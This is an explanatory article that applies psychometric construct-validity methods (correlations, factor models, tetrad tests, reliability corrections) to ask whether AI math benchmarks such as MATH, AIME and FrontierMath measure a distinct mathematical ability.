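# Do math benchmarks measure a distinct mathematical ability in AI models?

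## What the question means and which benchmarks it concerns

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Several of the best-known benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. When a language model does well on one of them, its developer usually presents the score as evidence that the model can reason mathematically. Psychologists have been making and debating such inferences from test scores to abilities for more than a century. By their standard, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with scores on tests of other abilities.

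Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this standard to two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that scores above average on MATH ought to score above average on FrontierMath. But if MATH scores predict FrontierMath scores no better than they predict scores on a geography or history quiz, there is no ground for naming a separate mathematical ability, because all these benchmarks may reflect one general tendency to do well on benchmarks. Kearns questioned whether models differ in mathematics in any way that their general level does not explain, not whether they can solve mathematics problems.

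### The benchmarks

GSM8K is the easiest of the benchmarks in this debate. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and the solver must work out how many cans remain (14). Answers are graded only on the final number. Cobbe and colleagues used the same rule to label training data, and noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

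MATH is much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, across seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus and five levels of difficulty. They wanted to measure problem-solving, meaning the choice and combination of heuristics, rather than routine calculation. One of the easier problems asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program checks it against the key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Six university students tried 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got eight right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical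 Olympiad (IMO) got 18.

Other benchmarks take their problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for students who have done well in an earlier round. Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, according to the instructions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, and there is no partial credit. The first question was to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since b + 7 divides 9b + 7 only if it also divides 56, the only possible bases are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

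The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2025* contains 30 such problems and scores answers by exact match. Because the test is so short, its scores are imprecise. The institute lists GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, at 27% with a standard error of 8 percentage points. *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has 45 imitation AIME problems written by students in an olympiad training programme. It uses a second model to check the final integer. Epoch AI rates these problems harder than the top level of MATH and easier than FrontierMath.

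FrontierMath is an Epoch AI benchmark of problems that mathematicians wrote for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a Tier 4 contributor recalled that the main constraint was that the answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, however abstract the question.

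One public sample in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to find the proportion of primes p for which the order of 2 modulo p is larger than the order of 3. The order of 2 modulo p is the smallest positive whole number k for which 2^k leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Models may run Python code while they work. They submit a short program that returns the answer, often an integer, and get one point if it is correct and none otherwise.

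In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Earlier scores are therefore based on many faulty problems. The benchmark now has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Agreement between tests, and the lack of it

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." The definition fits mathematical ability in AI if "models" replaces "people". Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the evidence for it has to come from a pattern of scores.

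The definition leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to the construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, contrasted this definition with a stricter account, on which the construct must exist and cause the scores, and argued that the stricter account is hard to defend for language models. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to tests, and researchers can check those relations.

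The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. Each AI model i has a score xᵢ on one benchmark and yᵢ on another, and with x̄ and ȳ for the average scores,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 only when the pairs of scores fall on a rising straight line. A rank correlation (usually Spearman's) applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. The two correlations can differ widely when one benchmark is much harder than the other. Suppose three models score 50, 90 and 98 on MATH and 2, 5 and 60 on FrontierMath. The models are in the same order on both benchmarks, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.66, because the largest gap on MATH is between the first two models and the largest gap on FrontierMath is between the last two.

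If two tests measure the same construct, their scores should correlate. This agreement is called convergent validity. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a lack of correlation does not show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added a second requirement, discriminant validity: a test should agree less with tests of different constructs than with tests of the same one, so a correlation can be too high. Their classic example was a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These results gave no sign that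 the test measured a separate ability. Kearns's worry about MATH has the same form.

Two tests can also agree because they share a format or a scoring rule, which is called a method effect. Campbell and Fiske proposed separating the two sources of agreement by measuring several traits, each with the same several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The example below uses illustrative numbers for mathematics and history, each tested with short answers that a program checks and with long written answers that an expert marks.

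| | Maths, short | History, short | Maths, written | History, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, short | (0.90) | | | |
| History, short | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Maths, written | **0.70** | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| History, written | 0.40 | **0.65** | 0.55 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well a test agrees with a repetition of itself. The bold figures are correlations between tests of the same ability in different formats, and convergence requires them to be well above zero. They should also exceed the two correlations of 0.40, between tests that differ in both ability and format, and ideally those of 0.60 and 0.55, between tests that share only a format. This table meets all these criteria. It also shows a method effect, since maths and history correlate at 0.55 or 0.60 within a format but only 0.40 across formats. (Campbell and Fiske's remaining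 criterion, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.) If every figure outside the brackets were 0.70, the two maths tests would converge just as well as before, but nothing would separate maths from history, and one general ability would explain the whole table.

GSM8K, MATH, the AIME tests and FrontierMath would all go under "Maths, short", which limits what their agreement can prove. Campbell and Fiske considered agreement between very similar methods closer to reliability than to validity. MATH and the AIME tests are very similar, since Hendrycks and colleagues took some of MATH's problems from the AIME. Scoring only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined, so a model may get the right number through memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut. For this reason, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With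 Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions whether such datasets clearly test mathematical reasoning.

A shared format can create the false appearance of discrimination as well as convergence. If every maths test needs an exact number and the history quiz is multiple choice, the maths tests may agree with one another more than with the quiz for that reason alone. The choice of comparison also matters because, as Campbell and Fiske pointed out, a trait can only be shown to differ from the particular traits it is compared with. A clear gap between maths and history would therefore not show whether maths differs from computer programming.

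### The factor model

With dozens of benchmarks, reading a correlation table by eye becomes impractical, and researchers turn to factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved variable that they infer from the way scores vary together across models. The basic equation, as Kearns gives it, holds for each AI model separately:

x = Lf + e

This equation treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of the model's levels on a few underlying factors, plus error. Here x is the list of the model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of its levels on k factors. L is a table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. A loading is how strongly that benchmark's score depends on that factor. The error, e, is everything in the scores that the factors don't account for, such as the effect of confusing wording in a particular question.

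Let benchmark 1 be MATH, benchmark 2 FrontierMath and benchmark 3 a history quiz, and let factor 1 be the supposed mathematical ability. Convergent validity means that L₁₁ and L₂₁ are both above zero. Discriminant validity means that L₃₁ is smaller than both. Taken literally, the discriminant condition is weak. A factor on which the two maths benchmarks load at 0.85 and the history quiz at 0.80 satisfies it, but that would be a general factor, the single factor on which nearly all benchmarks load, rather than a mathematical one.

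A more informative version of the equation includes both the general factor and a math factor, which is variation that several math benchmarks share beyond what the general factor explains. Suppose all scores have the same spread, and the factors and errors are independent of one another. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the sum, over the factors, of the products of their loadings. Suppose also that MATH, FrontierMath and the history quiz all load at 0.8 on the general factor, and that only MATH and FrontierMath load on the math factor, at 0.5. MATH and FrontierMath should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.89, and MATH and the history quiz at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Without the math factor, both correlations would be 0.64, which is the situation Kearns describes. Most of the correlation between the two math benchmarks in this example comes from the general factor, so a high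 correlation between them is, on its own, poor evidence of a math factor.

### What depends on the answer

Cronbach and Meehl thought that people who use tests in practice need constructs because they have to predict behaviour in new situations, for which nobody has yet measured a correlation. People who choose AI models are in the same position. Kearns gives the examples of filing taxes, pricing insurance and teaching children mathematics.

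Two models can have the same average over a wide range of benchmarks while one is ahead on MATH and the AIME. If a math factor exists, the model that is ahead is the better choice for a mathematical job that no benchmark covers. If only the general factor exists, its lead is luck or a quirk of the format, and a broad summary of all the scores is the better guide. Epoch AI already uses such a summary, a general index of capabilities. Its *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the index, which include the hardest level of MATH, the mock AIME and FrontierMath as well as chess puzzles and software engineering.

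In a well-known case in early 2025, a maths score led to a wrong prediction. OpenAI had announced that its model o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected it to win an easy gold at the IMO, where contestants must write proofs. A former IMO silver medallist then informally tested a smaller relative, o3-mini, which by OpenAI's count solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of Python. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported that, as far as anyone could tell, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, and attributed this mainly to the difference between finding a number and writing a proof. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public version could, so the test conditions may explain part of the gap. Later that year, other models reached gold-medal standard at the IMO.

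## What a pattern of correlations can and cannot establish

Math tests can correlate more strongly with one another than with history tests even when no math factor exists. Two invented cases show how this happens and how to detect it. Each case has two math tests, M1 and M2, and two history tests, H1 and H2. As in the example of MATH, FrontierMath and the history quiz, all scores have the same spread, and the factors and errors are independent of one another.

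### Two cases with four tests

In case A, every test loads 0.8 on a general factor. The math tests also load 0.4 on a math factor, and the history tests load 0.4 on a history factor. Statisticians call this a bifactor model because each score depends on the general factor and on one narrower, independent factor. Two tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and two tests of different subjects at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

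Comparing only AI models that are equal on the general factor shows what M1 and M2 share apart from it. The general factor accounts for 0.64 of the variance in each test, which leaves 0.36. The math factor accounts for 0.16 of the total variance in each test, so M1 and M2 still correlate at 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44 among these models.

Case B has only a general factor, on which the math tests load 0.95 and the history tests 0.75. M1 and M2 correlate at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and each correlates with the history tests at 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71. This gap of 0.19 arises because the math tests are better measures of the general factor. Anyone who looked only at the two correlations would wrongly infer a math factor, and would find the evidence stronger than in case A, where the gap is 0.16.

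| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| M1 with M2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| H1 with H2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Either maths test with either history test | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| r(M1,M2) × r(H1,H2) | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| r(M1,H1) × r(M2,H2) | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The history tests distinguish case B from case A. In case B they correlate at only 0.56 with each other, less than either does with the maths tests, which would be odd if history were a separate ability. The last two rows apply the tetrad test, which grew out of early research on human intelligence. If one factor explains everything, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Both rows then multiply the same four loadings, 0.95, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, so they must be equal. In case A they differ, because only the first row includes the extra agreement within each subject.

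An unequal tetrad shows that one factor is not enough, but not that the additional factor is mathematical. If the math tests load 0.894 on the general factor only, while the history tests load 0.716 on it and 0.537 on a history factor, every correlation is the same as in case A, yet there is no math factor. Four tests in two subjects cannot separate these possibilities, but replacing H2 with a law test that shares only the general factor with the others can. If a math factor exists, as in case A, r(M1,M2) × r(H1,law) is 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, while r(M1,H1) × r(M2,law) is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. If only history has its own factor, and the law test loads 0.716 on the general factor like the history tests, both products are 0.41.

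Correlations also come from a limited number of AI models, so the products never match exactly. With 30 independent AI models, a true correlation of 0.80 will come out between about 0.62 and 0.90 in 95% of samples. A single tetrad from such a sample is weak evidence either way, so researchers usually fit the competing factor models to the whole table of correlations instead.

### What measurement error does to the comparison

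Every score contains some chance error, from the particular questions on the test or from random variation in the model's answers. The error lowers correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Measurement error can make two different correlations look the same. If two maths tests have a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, their observed correlation will be 0.90 × √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.71. If a long history quiz with almost no measurement error has a true correlation of 0.75 with the more reliable maths test, their observed correlation will also be 0.75 × √0.9 = 0.71.

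Researchers can correct for the effect of measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. This correction dates back to the beginning of the study of general factors. The British psychologist Charles Spearman listed the "Elimination of Observational Errors" among his procedures in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). The correction depends on good estimates of reliability. An observed correlation of 0.85 between tests with estimated reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 would become 1.07, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1, so either the estimates are too low or the observed correlation is too high by chance. The correction also doesn't remove errors that the two tests share, such as those caused by practice material for both tests in a model's training data.

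Reliability also depends on which AI models take the test. It equals one minus the share of the variance in scores due to error. On AIME 2025, for example, the standard error can be about 8 points. Among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the reliability is 1 − 8²/25² = 0.90. Among models with closer scores, with a standard deviation of 12 points, it is 1 − 8²/12² = 0.56. A study restricted to the leading models will therefore tend to find lower correlations between short maths tests than a study of all models.

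Measurement error can even create case B. If all four tests had loadings of 0.95 without measurement error, and only the history tests were unreliable, with a reliability of 0.62, the history tests' loadings would fall to 0.75. The tetrad test has an advantage over comparing correlations one by one, because it still gives the right answer here. Each of its two products contains every test exactly once, so unreliability shrinks both by the same proportion, and equal products stay equal.

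### From a population of models to a single model

Even a perfectly measured correlation describes a group of AI models rather than any single model. It is easy to confuse three claims about mathematics. The weakest is that math tests rank models similarly, which a single general factor could explain. A stronger claim is that a math factor exists in some population of models, meaning that models with the same general ability differ consistently in mathematics. The strongest is that a single model has a mathematical capacity separate from its other capacities.

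Whether a factor analysis finds a math factor can depend on a few models. Suppose 36 general-purpose models take two math tests and two history tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.64, so one factor explains all the correlations. Suppose the sample also includes four specialists trained only on mathematics, which score two standard deviations above the average of the first 36 on both math tests and exactly average on both history tests. With all 40 models, the math tests correlate at 0.74 with each other and at 0.54 with the history tests, while the history tests still correlate at 0.64. The tetrad products are no longer equal (0.48 and 0.29), and a factor analysis would report a math factor. That factor describes a real difference between the specialists and the other models, but it gives no information about how any of the first 36 does mathematics.

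In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) made the general objection that factors extracted from benchmark scores "strongly depend on the employed population of systems and benchmarks". The ADeLe Team (2026), from the same project, explained that this matters more for AI than for people because the structure of human abilities is stable over time, whereas developers keep releasing new and more capable systems. If most models of one generation share a capability, or most lack it, it explains none of the differences among them, and factor analysis will not find it. A math factor could therefore appear while developers differ in how much they train on mathematics, and disappear once they all train on it heavily.

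The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. If a researcher analyses ten math benchmarks and one history quiz, the factor that best summarises all the scores will be mostly mathematical. The researcher may call it "general", and it will leave little correlation among the math benchmarks for a separate math factor to explain. Studies of language models have reported conflicting numbers of factors, which the ADeLe Team attributes to unstable populations and narrow sets of benchmarks.

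Kearns doubts that AI models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, which would make the public ones a biased sample. Models also change much faster than human abilities. Their known design features, above all size, affect nearly every score and can be mistaken for an ability.

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the dependence on a population by defining abilities in advance. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales, one of them for quantitative reasoning. Following written descriptions and examples, a language model rated how much of each ability each of 16,108 questions demands, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers estimate a system's ability on each scale by measuring how its success rate falls as the demand rises, and adding or removing other systems does not change that estimate.

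ADeLe makes ability profiles easier to compare over time, but it does not settle whether mathematics is a distinct ability. The researchers chose to include quantitative reasoning as one of the scales. They took the moderate correlations between scales as a sign of potentially distinct capabilities, but those correlations are between the demands of questions, not the abilities of AI systems. Questions that need mathematics often need no history, and this would be true even if the systems that are good at mathematics were also good at history. The ADeLe Team also reports that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little for prediction, provided researchers then select the most relevant dimensions. Predictive success is therefore weak evidence that any one dimension, such as quantitative reasoning, is a distinct ability.

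### Why a factor is not a part of the machine

Psychologists have struggled for decades with the step from a population to an individual. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, illustrated the problem with two teams of extraterrestrials who study cars. One team examines a few cars in detail and finds systems for storing fuel, burning it and cooling the car, as well as a transmission. The other compares the whole population of cars and finds that they vary in sportiness, reliability and luxury. Both descriptions are correct. Sporty cars may well have more cylinders, but sportiness is not a component of any car. And the second team does not find cooling among the ways cars differ, because nearly every car has a cooling system.

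A math factor may be like sportiness in cars, a useful summary of how AI models differ with no corresponding part inside any of them. It might arise, perhaps, because some developers train more on mathematics. Mathematical capacity may also be like a car's cooling system, present in every model and therefore invisible when models are compared. If every model in a sample solves all the problems in a grade-school test, the scores do not vary and cannot reveal a factor, although all the models can do the arithmetic. A missing math factor shows only that the models in the sample do not differ in mathematics, beyond their general level, in a way that the tests can detect. It is not evidence that models lack mathematical ability or a separate mechanism for it.

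Borsboom and colleagues describe a 1997 simulation by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and two co-authors in which each simulated person's scores varied over time according to their own structure, with between one and four factors. A single factor was enough to describe the differences between people, even though it was the wrong description of most individuals. This is possible because correlations between people depend partly on their average scores, and the structure of one person's variation over time does not determine the pattern of those averages across people. Later work showed that even if every individual follows the same one-factor structure, differences between individuals can have a structure of any complexity.

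Two variables can even be related in one direction within each individual and in the opposite direction across individuals. In a hypothetical example from Borsboom and colleagues, coffee makes each person more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic. Similarly, extra training on mathematics might lower each AI model's history score, while models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at history because their developers spent more on everything.

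Borsboom and Dolan (2006) also argued that a factor can be a real cause of differences between people without being a mechanism inside any of them. Their paper, *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, was a reply to an evolutionary psychologist who had treated g, the general factor in human intelligence tests, as a problem-solving mechanism in the brain. Differences in birth weight, for example, may be a common cause of differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, researchers could still infer a birth-weight factor from those outcomes. The factor would be real, but birth weight would not be a mechanism in anyone's body. Borsboom and Dolan quote Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, who wrote that it "could never have been discovered with N = 1", that is, by studying one person. Anatomists, by contrast, can establish that people have hearts without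 relying on differences in how efficiently those hearts work.

According to Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to so sharp a separation on the grounds that if a factor causes anything, it must do so within individuals. A general difference between people can affect an answer sheet only through what happens in each person who fills it in. The objection has force, but it concerns what must be true if a factor is a cause and provides no evidence that a given factor is one.

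Borsboom and colleagues allow that the two levels can match. Height, for instance, explains both why tall people can reach shelves that short people cannot and why a child can reach them after growing. But they argue that researchers have to establish the match case by case. For AI models, that means looking for evidence within a single model, such as by altering its training or internal workings and checking whether its performance changes in mathematics but not in other areas.

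### Three explanations of a general factor

The same caution applies to the main alternative to a math factor, a single general factor. Even if one general factor accounted for nearly all the variation in benchmark scores, that would not establish that AI models have one general ability. Psychologists have long had other explanations for the corresponding pattern in people, whose scores on different intelligence tests almost always correlate positively. This finding is called the positive manifold, and at least three accounts of it fit the data.

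Spearman explained the correlations among tests by a common cause. He thought people differ in g, a kind of mental energy that affects performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this account to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because temperature drives them all. The paper's main criticism of the account is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is, how it develops or how it operates in the brain. It contrasts the thermometers with an economic index, which summarises the success of many companies but causes none of it. A general index of AI capabilities could measure a common cause, as a thermometer does, or only summarise performance, as an economic index does. The correlations among benchmarks are compatible with both.

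According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a common cause. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Tests then correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 equally important bonds and each test uses 64 of them at random. Two tests will share about 41 bonds and correlate at 41/64 = 0.64. A general factor with loadings of 0.8 produces the same correlation, and because the samples are random, the tetrad products are also equal on average. If two maths tests shared 51 bonds instead of 41, they would correlate at 0.80, as in case A, even though no single mathematical ability caused the extra correlation.

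Thomson's account could also apply to AI models. A word problem and a history question both require a model to read English, keep track of the question and put the answer in the right form. Van der Maas and colleagues note that sampling theory predicts the positive correlations would disappear if tests could measure only what their designers intended.

Critics of Thomson have pointed out that some very narrow tests, which on his theory should sample few bonds, depend strongly on g. They also note that some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly, less than the theory would suggest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these criticisms is robust. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and that Thomson himself did not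 offer it as an accurate picture of the mind.

The third account, mutualism, has abilities that help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier to learn, for example, and better reasoning helps with new words. Van der Maas and colleagues give the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all abilities j other than i. Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. The first part of the equation describes ordinary growth that slows as it nears this limit. The second part adds the help from other abilities, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that j gives to i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

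If two abilities with limits K₁ and K₂ each help the other with strength m, their final levels are (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²). Each level depends on both limits, so if the limits are uncorrelated across people and vary equally, the abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.8 when m is 0.5. A strong correlation can therefore arise without any general ability at the start. The AI counterpart would be training in which progress in one skill, such as programming, speeds up progress in another, such as mathematics. One objection to mutualism in people is that g seems stable from about age three, when abilities have had little time to help one another, though proponents of mutualism dispute this reasoning.

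Correlations cannot show which of these accounts is correct. Van der Maas and colleagues report that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, call Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", although the two imply very different pictures of how the brain works. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), tentatively suggests that other features of the data might distinguish these two models. In a factor model with fewer factors than tests, the expected scores must lie on a flat surface with fewer dimensions than there are tests, but Thomson's model may impose no such limit. He offers this as an idea for someone to work out.

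So even if a single factor fit AI benchmark scores perfectly, models could still have many separate abilities that overlap in the tests or strengthen one another in training. The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to claim both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their performance is jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on similar ones. The two claims conflict only if the number of factors is taken to be the number of abilities. One factor can account for most of the differences between models even if each model has its own weak spots or all models share the same ones.

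### What would make the inference valid

Freiesleben compares three accounts, from the theory of psychological testing, of what a claim to measure mathematical ability requires beyond correlations. The most demanding, from the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the ability exist and cause the scores. For a language model, the best evidence of this would come from interpretability research, which traces behaviour to internal components. Freiesleben considers the results so far too narrow. Researchers have identified mechanisms for addition, for instance, but have not shown a robust mapping between internal structure and anything as broad as reasoning.

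The American psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. On their account, a developer who cites a MATH score as a reason to let a model teach algebra would have to defend each step of the argument from the score to that decision, and Messick would also weigh the consequences of using the score. This approach avoids any commitment to hidden abilities. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in deciding what mathematical ability is, and that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs needed to be based on a network of theory.

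Freiesleben therefore favours Cronbach and Meehl's account, which rests on such a network. He proposes that researchers write the network down before they build a benchmark. His example is reasoning, and he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would first design a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree. They would then combine the task scores into a score for the capability and compare its correlations with the ones the network predicts. Psychologists have struggled to test rich networks because the same people would need to sit many tests, but language models can take as many as researchers like.

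A network for mathematics might include the predictions, made in advance, that algebra, geometry and number theory belong together, that their combined score correlates strongly with logical reasoning, and that history tests correlate more strongly with one another than with maths or logic tests. Case B would contradict the last prediction, but a researcher who had predicted only a high correlation between two maths tests would have counted it as a success.

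Freiesleben concedes that a theory of human abilities may not carry over to language models. He also grants that when the correlations contradict the network, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. He advises suspecting the benchmark first, because the methods for validating AI benchmarks are still immature. The errors that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath give that advice some support. Yet a researcher who always blames the benchmark can defend any theory against contrary evidence, so the network also needs predictions whose failure would count against it.

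Borsboom and two co-authors had already objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. Freiesleben adds that if no such structure exists, agreement still partly justifies using words like "reasoning" about language models. The first claim holds only where models differ in the ability concerned. If every model in the sample has a separate mathematical mechanism, and it works equally well in all of them, the causal structure exists but does not affect the correlations.

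## Correlations between whole benchmarks

The simplest evidence is the correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that scores correlate slightly more strongly between benchmarks of the same kind than between benchmarks of different kinds. A larger 2026 study, which tested every model on every benchmark, found no such difference, but it grouped mathematics with law and common sense.

### Agreement within and between categories

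Epoch AI took the scores from its public database, the Benchmarking Hub, and kept only benchmarks that shared at least five AI models with each of the others. It sorted these benchmarks by hand into four categories (math, coding, reasoning and other) and computed the Spearman rank correlation for every pair. It used ranks because the scores on two benchmarks seldom fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. This is because benchmarks saturate at different times, and a benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them.

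The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's account gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in the summary but 15 in the description of the method, and one sentence swaps the same-category and different-category medians. Epoch AI's newsletter also gives 15 benchmarks and reports the medians as they are given here, so the swap is probably a mistake.

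If all the benchmarks had equal loadings, as in case A, the general factor would account for 68% of the variance in each score and category factors for another 11%. Among models with the same level of the general factor, two benchmarks from one category would still correlate at 0.11 / 0.32 = 0.34.

This calculation is only an illustration. It requires Pearson correlations from one set of models, whereas Epoch AI's medians summarise rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, with different sets of models for different pairs. It also assumes equal loadings, and case B showed that unequal loadings can produce such a gap without any narrower factor. Finally, 0.79 is a median over all the categories, not just mathematics, and the benchmarks filed under "other" may have little in common.

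Test conditions may also contribute to the gap. Epoch AI runs the hardest level of MATH, the mock AIME and FrontierMath in one software framework. Many of the other scores in its database come from outside leaderboards or from developers, who may prompt the models differently or let them reason for longer. Scores on the math benchmarks could therefore correlate partly because Epoch AI tested the models in the same way. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, would be a useful control because Epoch AI runs it in the same framework. If shared conditions explained the whole gap, math scores would correlate as strongly with GPQA Diamond scores as with one another.

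### How little five models can establish

A correlation from five models is almost worthless on its own. To find its margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation r with a formula due to Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.8 becomes z = 1.10, and with five models the standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.29 to 2.48, which corresponds to correlations from −0.28 to 0.99. The table gives the interval around an observed correlation of 0.80 for other numbers of models. The intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider.

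| Shared models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 53 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Counting the possible rankings leads to the same conclusion. Five models can finish in 120 orders, and eight of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with any given order. Two unrelated benchmarks would therefore agree this well by chance about 7% of the time.

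It would take more than 130 models in each of two separate samples to distinguish a single correlation of 0.79 from one of 0.68. A median over about a hundred benchmark pairs varies less than a single correlation, but the same models appear in many of the pairs, so their peculiarities don't average out. The models also aren't a random sample. Epoch AI warns that selection affects its correlations, and that benchmarks covering many years of models correlate more strongly because newer models do better than older ones at almost everything.

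### The math benchmarks on their own

Published scores are enough to calculate some of the correlations between individual math benchmarks. Epoch AI lists results on GSM8K, the mock AIME and the old version of FrontierMath in a table that accompanies its general index. In that table, 43 entries from 31 models have scores on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath. Some models appear more than once because Epoch AI tested them in different versions or with different amounts of reasoning. The rank correlation across these entries is about 0.89, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 if each model counts only once towards the sample size.

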